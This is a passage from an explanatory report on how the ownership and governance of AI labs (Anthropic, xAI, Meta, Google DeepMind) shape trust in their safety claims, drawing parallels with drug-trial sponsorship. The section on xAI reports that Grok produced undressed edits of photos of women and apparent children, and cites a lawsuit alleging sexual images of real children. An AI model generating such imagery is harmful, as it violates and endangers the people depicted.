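Anthropic's most notorious early investor was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in fraud in 2022. FTX bought much of an early class of non-voting stock. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment, a company that trades private shares, reports that the bankrupt exchange's administrators sold its stake of about 8% to institutional investors in 2024 for $884 million. The objection to FTX was about the source of its money, which is of little help to an outsider judging Anthropic's safety claims, because the shares gave FTX no say in decisions and it no longer owns them.

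Amazon's and Google's investments are a more serious concern, because both companies sell computing power and compete in AI. Augment puts Amazon's total commitment at up to $33 billion, part of which depends on Anthropic reaching certain milestones. Time reported in 2024 that each company owned less than 15% of Anthropic. Anthropic has responded that neither can vote, which is a good answer to the fear that they might dismiss directors or end the trust.

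An investor without votes can still refuse to provide more money. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Google bought about $10 billion of shares alongside the listing. Another $10 billion is available under a conditional agreement. Broadcom, which supplies Anthropic with computing equipment and offers to lend it money towards the cost, bought about $1 billion of shares. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute, a research group, had warned in Time that a company needing capital to keep up might have to accept whatever terms a large technology company offered.

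Anthropic's spending commitments may now restrict it more than any shareholder does. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that the company has promised to spend roughly $800 billion on computing and had $131 billion on hand. The listing and the accompanying private sale added about $117 billion, by Zinner's account. The rest has to come from future revenue or new investors. The gap does not mean that Anthropic is in trouble, because it will pay over many years and its sales are growing fast. But a trustee considering whether to demand a long pause would know that it would cut revenue while the payments were still due.

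### Dropping the promise to pause alone

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promises to stop developing more dangerous models even if its rivals continued. These were probably its most valuable safety commitments, because keeping them would have cost the company a great deal.

Anthropic holds that a pause works only if everyone joins. Mowshowitz reads the October filing to mean that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will take the other steps needed to slow AI development only if the rest of the industry does too. There is a reasonable case for this. If Anthropic stopped and OpenAI, Google and xAI carried on, the world would get the same dangerous systems slightly later, and a developer that worries about them would have less influence.

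Anthropic could have reasoned the same way when it made the original promise, because it had rivals then too. The promise has since become harder to keep. A commitment that lasts only until it becomes hard to keep doesn't help outsiders predict what the company will do when the danger arrives. The public also had no way to enforce the promise.

The change is also the best available evidence about the trust, but it is hard to interpret. In 2023 Anthropic said the trust could, for example, ensure that the company put careful testing for catastrophic risks ahead of being first to market. The trustees advise the board on such questions, and they had the right to elect most of its members. Outsiders can't tell whether the trustees supported the change, opposed it in private or had little influence over it.

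In an amended filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Admitting this just before selling shares goes against Anthropic's interest in one respect, because it invites closer scrutiny from regulators, but it also signals to investors that the company's progress is accelerating. Under the February policy, reaching a threshold no longer commits Anthropic to stop unilaterally.

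### Refusing the Pentagon's terms

Anthropic also made a costly choice in the other direction when it asked the US Department of Defense for assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers it considers a security danger.

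The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the lawsuits that followed in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

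Anthropic kept to this principle after a very powerful customer had made clear that doing so would be expensive. That makes the refusal much better evidence of integrity than a system card or a policy document, because a company can easily announce principles it doesn't hold. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* suggested in June that PBC status might make some investors value the stock less, particularly if disputes like this one drew attention to that status, so the refusal may have cost Anthropic more than government contracts.

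The refusal may have had some commercial benefits, because civilian customers and engineers could well prefer a company that stands up to the military. Anthropic also could not have known how far the government would go, and if it expected a mild response, it thought it was risking less than it eventually lost. Its willingness to keep fighting once it knew the consequences is therefore more persuasive than the original refusal.

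Outsiders can learn more from the episode about Anthropic's managers than about its ownership. The managers could have made the same choice in an ordinary company, and PBC status mainly made it harder for shareholders to sue them for it. The episode also concerned what customers may do with Claude, so someone who believes Anthropic's stated limits on military use has little reason to conclude that it would delay a dangerous model while OpenAI released one.

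### The listing and the "not a safe AI company" statement

Anthropic announced on June 1, 2026 that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing to the US securities regulator. It went public on November 19. The Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares for about $81 billion and that the share price rose 17% on the first day, valuing the company at roughly $1.75 trillion.

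The listing gave the public far more information about the trust and the founders' powers than it had before. Investors can sue over false statements in a prospectus, so its claims are more credible than those in a blog post. But few people other than professional investors read prospectuses, and Anthropic wrote its own for people deciding whether to buy shares.

A day before the listing, the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the statement accuses the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cite the February decision on pausing. Signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark, a physicist who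 campaigns on AI risk. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures by November 24.

The filing supports the factual part of the accusation. By Mowshowitz's reading, using AI to improve AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if it fails at this. The conclusion that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company" is less certain, because a company can pursue a dangerous technology more carefully than others do, and the phrase could apply to every leading developer.

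The range of signers is also weaker evidence than it seems. They included safety researchers, who think Anthropic takes too much risk, and accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster and mostly resent Anthropic's warnings. Agreement between opponents is impressive when they agree for the same reason, but these two groups could sign the same sentence while disagreeing about almost everything Anthropic should do differently.

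The rise in the share price a day later reflected investors' estimates of future profits. A company that takes risks with other people's safety can be very profitable, so the rise was not a rebuttal.

### Whether the warnings serve Anthropic

According to KSL's summary, Anthropic has warned that AI could kill up to eight billion people. The company has also argued for the industry to slow down. Critics say such warnings serve a leading company by making its product sound powerful, supporting rules that newcomers would struggle to meet, and helping to justify giving control to seven founders who own about a tenth of the company.

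Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's filing for investors mentions existential risk only briefly, and he thinks it plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. This is evidence against the simplest version of the charge, that Anthropic uses its warnings mainly to impress investors, because if that were true, they would be prominent in the filing. It is also a reason for concern, because a company that describes a danger as more or less serious depending on its audience is harder to believe about that danger.

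The charge is more plausible when applied to a slowdown. If every developer slowed at the same rate, the leaders would keep their lead, and Axios judged in June that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and xAI. But a slowdown would also hurt Anthropic, whose quarterly revenue growth had fallen to 45% by the third quarter and which has $800 billion of computing to pay for. Outsiders therefore can't settle the matter by asking who would benefit.

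Anthropic answers that it can do useful safety research only on the most advanced models, and that commercial success pays for building them. By staying competitive, it also hopes to start a "race to the top" in which rivals copy its precautions. This could be correct, but sincere and insincere companies would say roughly the same thing. Like OpenAI's argument that rivals without a charity would be worse, it also includes no point at which the company should stop. Anthropic's reason for redacting much of METR's November review of its progress, that the evidence could help other developers move faster, is similarly hard to judge because it could be sincere or self-serving.

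The most useful evidence is therefore what Anthropic does when it alone stands to lose. In 2026 it accepted such a loss in its dispute with the Pentagon, but avoided a potentially much larger one by dropping its promise to pause. A reader could reasonably conclude that the company has real principles and that competition limits how much it will sacrifice for them. Colson came to a similar view in 2024. He thought Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, but said that no corporate structure was adequate for governing AI and that governments should do it.

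### What the public noticed

Polls show only faint signs that any of this changed public opinion. Some people Slingshot Strategies interviewed in spring 2026 praised Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic made a small gain in Morning Consult's tracking over a period that included both that refusal and the February change on pausing. Even if both events strongly affected the few people who followed them, the effects could have cancelled out.

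In Verasight's June survey, after months of news coverage, most people still didn't know enough to say whether they trusted Anthropic or the government more to judge a model's safety. None of the surveys discussed here included questions about the listing, the founders' controlling share or the Center for AI Safety's statement.

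## Founder-run and corporate-owned labs: xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind

Few people know that a charity appoints OpenAI's directors or that trustees elect some of Anthropic's, but the owner is often the one thing people do know about xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Google were famous long before they released chatbots, so people judge their safety claims partly by what they already think of Musk's politics, Facebook's handling of personal data or Google's search engine. These opinions can be a sensible guide to how an owner will behave, but they can also be prejudices with no bearing on whether a model is safe.

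### How xAI lost its public purpose

Musk set up xAI in March 2023, according to the Nevada Secretary of State's *Filing History* (2023). On paper, its status as a Nevada benefit corporation subjected it to more outside oversight than Anthropic's status in Delaware does. The Decoder reported that Nevada law required xAI to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report. The Future of Life Institute notes that Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that strays from its mission, a power Delaware's attorney general lacks.

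xAI gave all this up in May 2024, while Musk was in a legal fight with OpenAI over its public mission. The change reached the press a year later, when CNBC found it in state records, as MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* recounts. In the meantime Fortune (2025) had named xAI among the developers that had chosen to be public benefit corporations, and the Future of Life Institute still listed it as one in July 2025.

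Musk then combined xAI with two of his other companies. In March 2025 xAI bought X, his social network, for $33 billion in shares, and in February 2026 SpaceX bought xAI. Reuters, in *SpaceX acquires xAI in record-setting deal* (2026), put the price at $250 billion and expected questions about conflicts of interest. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing, *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), treats both purchases as deals between "entities under common control", because Musk controlled the buyer and the seller each time.

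Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) reports that xAI owed billions of dollars and earned much of its small revenue from Musk's other businesses. *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Tesla, Musk's car company, had just invested $2 billion in xAI. A funder can sometimes restrain a reckless developer by threatening to withhold money, but that threat is weak when the funder's chief executive also runs the developer.

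SpaceX's shareholders have no more power over Musk. Fortune reports that before the listing, public pension fund officials complained that he would control the company with about 42% of its equity. SpaceX's charter also lets him own businesses that compete with it. The AI unit is now called SpaceXAI, and Constantin (2026), in *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*, reports that Musk plans to rename it again to match the president's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

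### Blaming Musk for Grok

In January 2026, X users were prompting Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photos of women, and in some reported cases photos of apparent children, to make them appear undressed. Several countries blocked Grok. Musk's control matters much more if xAI foresaw what users would ask for and accepted the risk than if nobody there foresaw it.

SpaceX's filing partly supports the second reading. The company sells Grok with modes called "Spicy" and "Unhinged", and it told investors that these modes raise the risk of "nonconsensual or exploitative imagery". Musk had promised an AI with a "rebellious streak" when he founded xAI. But SpaceX filed the document in June 2026, after the scandal, so the warning does not prove that anyone at xAI recognised the danger beforehand.

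MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (2026) reports that on December 1 the state sued Musk personally, along with xAI, X and SpaceX. The state alleges that Grok made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that warnings from staff were ignored. These are still only allegations, but if a court finds that Musk overrode his staff, it will show that people had good reason to blame the owner.

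Grok has a poor reputation in Britain. YouGov tracks whether people's general impression of each AI brand is positive or negative, and Grok scored −22.4 against an average of −1.2. It also scored well below average for accuracy. A separate YouGov poll during the image scandal found that Musk remained very unpopular in Britain. These figures cannot show how much of Grok's poor reputation comes from Musk, because the same people dislike both and most of them have probably never tested the chatbot's accuracy.

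Ratings from people who have used the products help a little in separating views of a product from views of its owner. TechRadar's *Claude wins out in major user satisfaction survey, beating Gemini and ChatGPT* reports YouGov's satisfaction scores from March to July 2026. Claude led with a net 56.2, Gemini followed with 46.5, and Grok and Apple's Siri came near the bottom of the top ten. Apple is widely admired, so a weak product can evidently earn poor ratings without a notorious owner. Grok's low scores may also partly reflect its quality, although users who dislike Musk may be harder to please.

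In September 2026 SpaceX released Grok 4.7 with safety upgrades, according to *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026). Researchers could use this ordinary safety claim to test how an owner affects trust by showing it to people with and without Musk's name attached. None of the polls discussed here did so.

### Musk's politics and Tesla's sales

*The Musk Partisan Effect on Tesla Sales* (Gillingham, Kotchen and colleagues, 2025) is the best measurement of a founder's effect on a product. It estimates how many sales Tesla lost because of Musk's political activity after he bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022. Tesla had other problems at the time, including an ageing range and new competitors, so a fall in sales alone would not have shown that Musk was the cause. The four Yale economists therefore looked for a difference in sales between Democratic-voting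 and Republican-voting areas.

They had monthly registrations of new electric and hybrid cars in every US county from March 2020 to April 2025. For each county they calculated the Democratic share of the vote, averaged over the 2020 and 2024 presidential elections. Their first method fits a straight line before October 2022 and lets it bend afterwards:

Tesla sales = γ × (month × Democratic share) + δ × (months since October 2022 × Democratic share) + county effect + state-by-month effect

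Sales here means new Teslas per 10,000 registered vehicles. The county effect removes permanent differences, such as some places always buying more Teslas, and the state-by-month effect removes anything that hit a whole state at once, such as a new subsidy. The remaining difference is due to politics. Before October 2022, an entirely Democratic county's lead in monthly sales over an entirely Republican one would have grown by about 0.15 cars each month (γ). Afterwards it would have shrunk by about 0.05 a month, so the change in the trend, δ, is about −0.2. After 30 months, a county that votes 60% Democratic would be buying about 3.5 fewer Teslas a month per 10,000 vehicles than under the old trend.

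The same calculation for other electric and hybrid cars gives +0.19, almost the same number with the opposite sign. Nearly every buyer who left Tesla seems to have bought a competitor's electric or hybrid car.

The first method assumes that Democrats' preference for Teslas would have kept growing at the same pace, which becomes harder to believe with each passing year. The economists' second method, a triple difference, compares how the gap between Tesla's and its competitors' sales changed in more and less Democratic counties. It assumes only that, without Musk, Democrats' preference for Teslas over similar cars would have shifted in the same way as Republicans'. The two groups' preferences had moved roughly in parallel before October 2022, especially in the last year before that date. Each buyer who switches from Tesla to a competitor changes the gap by two cars, so the economists halve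 the result.

| Estimate for October 2022 to April 2025 | Straight-line method | Triple difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teslas not sold because of Musk's politics | 1.02 million | 1.26 million |
| As a share of Teslas actually sold | 67% | 83% |
| Extra sales for other electric and hybrid cars | 17% | 22% |

The direction of the effect is convincing. Sales of competing cars showed no reversal in Democratic counties, and in NBC polls the share of Democrats with a negative view of Musk rose from 28% in August 2021 to 92% in March 2025. The size is less certain. Both methods measure only the difference between the parties, so the economists get a total by assuming that Musk had no effect on Republican buyers. They checked this against a YouGov poll and concluded that any error in the assumption could shift the total by no more than 8% either way. A bigger worry is that new competing models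 may have suited buyers in Democratic cities better than those in the Republican countryside of the same state, which would look like a Musk effect in either method. The estimate that Tesla would have sold 150% more cars a month in early 2025 also depends on its growth continuing almost unchecked as the competition improved.

Even a precise figure for lost sales would be a poor measure of how far a founder's politics make his safety claims less believable, because lost sales combine objections to the founder with real doubts about the product. Someone who buys another brand to avoid enriching Musk may have no doubts about Tesla's crash tests. In Slingshot Strategies' interviews, many people agreed with Musk's warning about AI but did not trust him to manage the danger.

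Reputational damage may also fade. AP-NORC's *Many hold unfavorable impressions of Musk and Tesla* (2025) found that 57% of Americans viewed Musk unfavourably and about half viewed Tesla negatively. The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026) found that Tesla was among the companies whose reputations improved most that year, though it started from a low point and Musk had by then left his government job.

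### Party politics without a partisan owner

The Axios Harris Poll 100, an annual ranking of company reputations by the news site Axios and the polling firm Harris, can be used to examine whether party loyalties affect the reputations of AI companies whose owners are not politicians. According to Axios (2026), 6,226 Americans were asked in December 2025 to name the two companies with the best reputations and the two with the worst. Harris listed the 100 companies named most often. Between February 13 and March 3, 2026, 18,523 other people said which of the 100 they knew, and each rated a few of those. Harris then combined the answers of about 325 raters per company into a score for each.

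Harris asks only people who say they are familiar with a company to rate it, so Anthropic's 15th place reflects the opinion of a minority. Harris also changed its formula in 2026, dropping attributes such as growth, innovation and values and adding relevance. It says that scores moved by 0.1 points on average, but individual companies' scores may have changed more. With 325 raters, perhaps 130 come from each party. If individual scores typically differ from the average by about 20 points, a gap between the parties has a margin of error of about five points, and a change in that gap over two years has a margin of about seven.

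OpenAI's partisan gap passes that test. Axios (2026) reports that Republicans scored OpenAI one point higher than Democrats did in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. OpenAI ranked 68th in both years, so a gain among Republicans probably offset a loss among Democrats. Axios says the gaps for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok also widened but gives no figures. Axios puts the average gap among the ten most admired companies at 2.3 points. SpaceX and Nvidia were in Republicans' top ten.

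The Washington Times (2026) suggests that OpenAI's turn towards profit hurt public sentiment. The restructuring may well have bothered some people, but it cannot explain why the gap also widened for Nvidia, a chipmaker that never had a charitable mission to abandon. A partisan owner cannot explain OpenAI's gap either, because a charity controls the company and the industry's most famous Republican donor was suing it.

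The Harris Poll gives a better explanation, which applies to the whole industry. Democrats increasingly worry about lost jobs and about a few companies holding too much power, while Republicans have warmed to a technology that President Trump promotes. AI companies' reputations therefore depend partly on who is in the White House, and trust in a company could rise in one party and fall in the other even if its owners and safety tests stayed the same.

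Anthropic's gap was effectively zero, at one point. The company had angered the Trump administration by refusing to lift its limits on military use, which may have offset the industry's general drift towards Republicans. The small gap may also reflect who rated the company. Anthropic is much better known among Democrats, so the Republicans who knew it well enough to rate it may have been unusually keen on AI. The poll has no 2024 figure for Anthropic because it first included the company in 2026.

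### Meta and Zuckerberg's votes

When Facebook went public in 2012, it sold shares with one vote each, and Zuckerberg kept shares with ten votes each. SpaceX copied that ratio, according to Moneywise. Meta's recent annual statements to shareholders show that Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes with roughly 13% of the shares, so the other shareholders cannot outvote him. In 2019, 68% of the votes from outside investors supported a proposal to replace him as chairman, but it failed, Business Insider reported.

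Because Zuckerberg controls Meta, he can revise its safety commitments alone. In July 2024 he published a letter arguing that openly released models would be safer than closed ones because more people could inspect them. A year later he wrote that superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people, would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. The second letter may well be wiser, but outsiders who relied on the first had only Zuckerberg's opinion to go on, which he then changed.

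However, hardly anyone seems to rate Meta by its voting rules. The table shows who controls each company, its score in the 2024 Harris poll and, where Axios reported one, its party gap in 2026.

| Company | Who controls it | Score, 2024 | Party gap, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | Many shareholders | 81.2 | Widening |
| Alphabet (Google) | Its two founders | 77.6 | Not reported |
| Microsoft | Many shareholders | 77.5 | Not reported |
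| OpenAI | A charity | 71.8 | 12 points |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 59.6 | Widening |
| X | Elon Musk | 58.8 | Widening |

Alphabet scored 18 points more than Meta, so founder control again does not explain the ratings. Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024) traces Meta's trouble to the Cambridge Analytica scandal of 2018 and the advertising boycotts of 2020. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, scored 60.7, so the three companies known mainly for social media had similar scores regardless of ownership. Americans and machine-learning researchers also expressed low confidence in Facebook in 2018 and 2019, which fits the same pattern.

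Axios' *X vs. Nvidia* (2024) gives a different explanation, that the public rewards companies with proven AI products and Meta, which had only recently added chatbots to Instagram and Facebook, wasn't yet getting credit for its AI. Nvidia fits this theory poorly. As the article acknowledges, most consumers never use Nvidia's products directly and could not say what they do, so they can hardly have judged their quality for themselves. They may have judged the company by its share price or its lack of memorable scandals.

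Familiarity alone does not explain the scores either. People know both Google and Meta well, yet this helps Google and hurts Meta, so familiarity seems to strengthen whatever impression a company has already made. Doubts about Meta's AI safety claims began with Facebook's handling of personal data. They are reasonable, since Mark Zuckerberg has been in charge throughout and people have 20 years of evidence for predicting his conduct. But that evidence concerns privacy and harmful content much more than dangerous AI models, so it is a better guide to Meta's priorities than to whether a particular safety test was sound.

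### Google DeepMind's attempts at independence

Of these labs, only DeepMind tried and failed to get a more protective structure from its owner. Google bought the London company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. Press reports at the time said DeepMind's founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google agreed to set one up but did not say who was on it, and in January 2017 The Guardian was still asking what had happened to it.

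DeepMind's leaders also wanted legal independence because they thought a single company should not control very powerful AI. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they had negotiated with Google for years over a separate structure, and had considered a legal form used by nonprofits. Google ended the talks that year without granting independence. In April 2023 it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI lab, and put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge of the combined lab.

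One argument for the merger is that Hassabis now runs the research behind Google's main AI products and can influence what the company releases. A semi-independent lab can refuse to build a dangerous model, but its parent can still build one elsewhere. Hassabis is an employee, however, so Google's managers can overrule or replace him, and no outside board has the power to object.

Google's pledge on weapons showed how much a lab's commitments depend on its parent company. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a Pentagon contract to analyse drone footage, Google published AI principles that ruled out, among other applications, weapons and any surveillance that violates international norms. Time reported in 2024 that DeepMind's leaders had already secured a promise, when Google bought the lab in 2014, that the military would not use their technology. Also in 2024, nearly 200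 DeepMind employees signed a letter urging the company to end its military contracts.

In February 2025 Google removed the list. Hassabis and another executive signed the explanation, which argued that democracies should lead the development of AI and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on national security. Many people find that argument persuasive, and Google had never promised to keep the list permanently. Still, the 2018 pledge was a safety commitment that no outsider could enforce, and it lasted less than seven years. Anthropic held to similar limits in 2026 at considerable cost, so commercial pressure did not make Google's decision inevitable.

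Google does not appear to have lost much public trust over the change. Gemini's net trust rose in Morning Consult's tracking over the year from April 2025, though that period starts too late to capture any fall immediately after the announcement. Most Gemini users probably never heard the news, and those who did may have disapproved of Google without thinking any worse of its chatbot. DeepMind's own reputation is even harder to trace, because Harris counts subsidiaries as part of their parent companies and so attributes any credit or blame the lab earns to Google.

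## Drug companies: what sponsorship does to trial results and to belief in them

Medicine has better evidence than AI on how company funding affects belief in a company's claims. Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and researchers have compared these with independent trials since the 1990s. *Adoption of the voluntary conflict of interest statement on PubMed* puts industry spending on research into drugs, biotechnology and medical devices at about $60 billion a year. Companies also spend more on clinical drug trials than the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research. A doctor reading a sponsored trial is in much the same position as someone reading an AI developer's system card, because in both cases the company that paid for the test gains from a good result.

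### Sponsored trials favour the sponsor

In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, combines 75 papers that compare company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The version on Cochrane's website dates from 2017 and covers papers published up to February 2015. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* puts the number of trials behind the 75 papers at more than 8,000.

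Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to find that the sponsor's product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If 50% of independent studies favoured a drug, about 64% of sponsored ones would. Their written conclusions were 1.34 times as likely to favour the product. In the University of Sydney's *Industry funding biases drug study findings* (2017), the review's senior author, Lisa Bero, calls this "definitive evidence" of bias. That is stronger than the review's own grades for the evidence, which are "moderate" on results and "low" on conclusions.

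The Cochrane review provides good evidence about how sponsorship affects claims that a product works, but almost none about claims that it is safe. This gap matters here because AI safety claims are mostly about harm. Only four papers compared how sponsored and independent studies reported side effects. Sponsored studies could be anything from a third less likely to nearly three times as likely to report favourable results, and Cochrane rated the quality of this evidence "very low".

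Sponsored studies did as well as others at assigning patients randomly, keeping track of them and reporting the planned outcomes. They did better at blinding, which means hiding from patients and doctors who gets which treatment. Cochrane concluded that the standard checks for bias could not explain why sponsored studies had results more favorable to the sponsor.

### How an honest trial can mislead

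A company can bias the evidence without inventing any data. *Adoption of the voluntary conflict of interest statement on PubMed* lists the likely ways, starting with the choice of comparator, the treatment the new drug is tested against. Patients want to know whether the drug works better than the best existing treatment at its proper dose, but a company can test it against a placebo or a weak dose of a rival drug and accurately report that its drug did better.

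The choice of outcomes can also favor the sponsor. A trial of a heart drug can measure cholesterol, which changes within weeks, instead of heart attacks, which take years to count. A trial can also measure many outcomes. A useless drug with a 5% chance of looking effective on each of ten independent outcomes has about a 40% chance of looking effective on at least one. The company can then report that outcome and leave out the others without publishing a false number.

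Selective publication can mislead readers even if every trial is flawless. Suppose a company runs eight trials, four of which favour its drug, and publishes those four and one of the others. Readers see a success rate of 80% when the real rate is 50%. Standard quality checks examine one published trial at a time, so they can't detect the three unpublished ones.

Some of the difference probably also has an innocent cause, which is that companies are good at picking drugs that work. A company that has spent years on laboratory work and small trials will usually pay for a large one only if it expects success, while a public funder may prefer to test a doubtful treatment. But picking good drugs doesn't easily explain another of Cochrane's findings, that the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their own results less often than those of other studies did. A good choice of drug would not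 lead researchers to describe it more generously than their data allow. That finding comes from only six papers, though, and its confidence interval nearly includes no difference.

Some drug companies have done worse things than emphasise favourable results. *Reporting funding source or conflict of interest in abstracts* (Buffel du Vaure, Boutron and colleagues, 2014) notes that lawsuits have made public internal documents showing that companies selectively reported favourable results and changed the interpretation to suit their drugs. *The effects of industry funding and positive outcomes* (Tijdink, Smulders and colleagues, 2019) cites Study 329, a company-sponsored trial of an antidepressant in adolescents. When other researchers reanalysed its data, they found serious side effects that the original publication had not reported.

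An AI developer has much the same freedom when it tests its own model. It chooses the tests, how hard its testers try to provoke dangerous behaviour, which earlier model to use for comparison, and what to publish. A system card could therefore give too favourable a picture even if every number in it is correct. Researchers can't yet measure how often this happens in the way Cochrane did, because they would need many comparable tests by developers and by outsiders.

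### What doctors do when they see the funder's name

In 2012 Aaron Kesselheim of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston and his colleagues published an experiment on whether doctors discount sponsored trials. Science-Based Medicine's *News flash doctors aren't all compliant pharma drones* quotes it at length. The researchers invented three drugs, for high cholesterol, diabetes and angina, and summarized imaginary high-, medium- and low-quality trials of each, all with similar and statistically significant benefits. Each summary named the NIH or one of the 12 largest drug companies as the funder, or named no funder, which made 27 versions in all.

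According to NEJM Clinician, 269 of the 503 US internists the researchers approached took part. Each read three summaries, one per drug, that together covered all three quality levels and all three funding versions. The researchers told the doctors to assume that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, had approved the drugs, that insurance covered them, and that academics had published the trials in a leading journal.

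The doctors trusted company-funded trials less. When a summary named a company as the funder, rather than naming no funder, the odds that doctors would rate the trial as highly rigorous were 37% lower, the odds that they had confidence in its results were 29% lower, and the odds that they would prescribe the drug were 32% lower. The odds that they would prescribe a drug were half as high after a company-funded trial as after an NIH-funded one. If 50 in 100 doctors would prescribe the drug after an NIH trial, about 33 would after a company trial.

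The doctors were good at recognising study quality, and they had more confidence in better trials regardless of who had paid for them. But they marked down industry funding "similarly for high-quality studies and low-quality studies", Kesselheim told Medical Xpress (2012). He and his colleagues thought a trial's credibility should depend mainly on its methods, since a sponsor has less room to influence the result of a well-blinded randomised trial. "Believe the data", an editorial in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*, also objected to the doctors' scepticism.

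Cochrane's later findings support the doctors. If sponsorship bias comes mainly from choices that quality checks miss, a rigorous trial deserves some of the same suspicion as a weak one. Science-Based Medicine similarly argues that selective reporting can taint even the best-designed trial, and NEJM's *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* (2012) also defends the doctors. None of this shows that the penalty was the right size, which depends on the conflict-of-interest discount that economists have tried to measure. Too large a penalty can also harm patients. Kesselheim and his colleagues mention a large, well-designed trial that many of a journal's readers thought did not justify changing their practice, partly because a company had funded it, so patients may have missed a useful treatment.

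### Two experiments that found no discount

Tijdink and colleagues emailed 1,566 Dutch psychiatrists in 2014 and analysed 393 responses. Each psychiatrist read one summary of an imaginary trial comparing a new antipsychotic, "vinquerine", with an established drug, olanzapine, and a placebo. In half of the versions, a fictional company had funded the trial and employed the second author as a consultant, while the rest mentioned no funding. The results also varied, independently of the funding. Vinquerine either beat olanzapine, or only equalled it and had important side effects.

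Buffel du Vaure and colleagues ran a similar test on French general practitioners, using 75 real company-funded trials with the drug names removed. The table compares the three experiments.

| | US internists | Dutch psychiatrists | French general practitioners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Participants | 269 | 393 | 354 |
| What the company version disclosed | Company funding and the lead author's financial tie | Company funding and the second author's consultancy | Company funding, with or without the authors' ties |
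| Comparison | No funder named, or NIH funding | No funder named | No funder named |
| Effect on belief in the results | Odds of confidence 29% lower than with no funder named | Credibility 4.64 out of 10, against 4.76 with no funder named | Up 0.2 points out of 10 for funding alone, down 0.4 for funding and ties, neither statistically significant |

The Dutch psychiatrists also rated the trial about equally relevant to their patients whether its funding was disclosed (5.30) or not (5.16).

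These results conflict less than they seem to. The "half as willing" figure compares company money with public money, and neither European experiment had a publicly funded version. The fair comparison is between a named company and no named funder. On that comparison, the American effect on confidence was about 0.19 standard deviations, by a standard conversion from odds, which would be a drop of about 0.36 points on the Dutch scale. The Dutch confidence interval includes drops of up to 0.47 points, so that experiment can't rule out an effect of the American size. The French researchers designed their experiment to detect an effect of 0.5 standard deviations, more than twice the size of the American one.

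The American figure may also be too high. *Why I Applaud the Skeptical Physicians* reports that the participants knew the trials were fictional and that the study was about funding disclosure. But according to Science-Based Medicine, the invitation described it only as a study of how doctors make prescribing decisions. If the doctors knew the real aim, some may have given the sceptical answer they thought a good doctor should give. Both European teams hid their aim from participants.

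The psychiatrists may have missed the disclosure or, as Tijdink and colleagues suggest, assumed that a company was paying for a trial of a new drug whether or not the summary mentioned it. Disclosure can change readers' beliefs only if they had not already assumed what was disclosed. Readers of a system card know that the developer wrote it, and many Americans already suspect AI companies of self-interest. An ordinary owner may therefore reduce trust in a developer only a little further, while an owner that people see as disinterested could increase it, as NIH funding did for the American trials. This is an inference from drug trials, and nobody has tested it on AI safety claims.

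The psychiatrists agreed strongly, at 8.0 out of 10, that a drug company can influence study results. But those most critical of the industry rated the sponsored summary no more harshly than the others did.

The psychiatrists did doubt good news. They rated the summary in which vinquerine came out ahead 4.29 for credibility, against 5.10 for the one in which it did not. The drug also had fewer side effects in the favorable summary, so the result may have seemed too good to be true. A disappointing result from a company-funded trial should earn extra belief because it goes against the company's interest, but good or bad news had the same effect on the psychiatrists' ratings whether or not a company had paid for the trial. If professionals miss that distinction, an AI developer probably can't count on the public to reward it for publishing a worse risk rating than it expected.

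### Readers who never learn who paid

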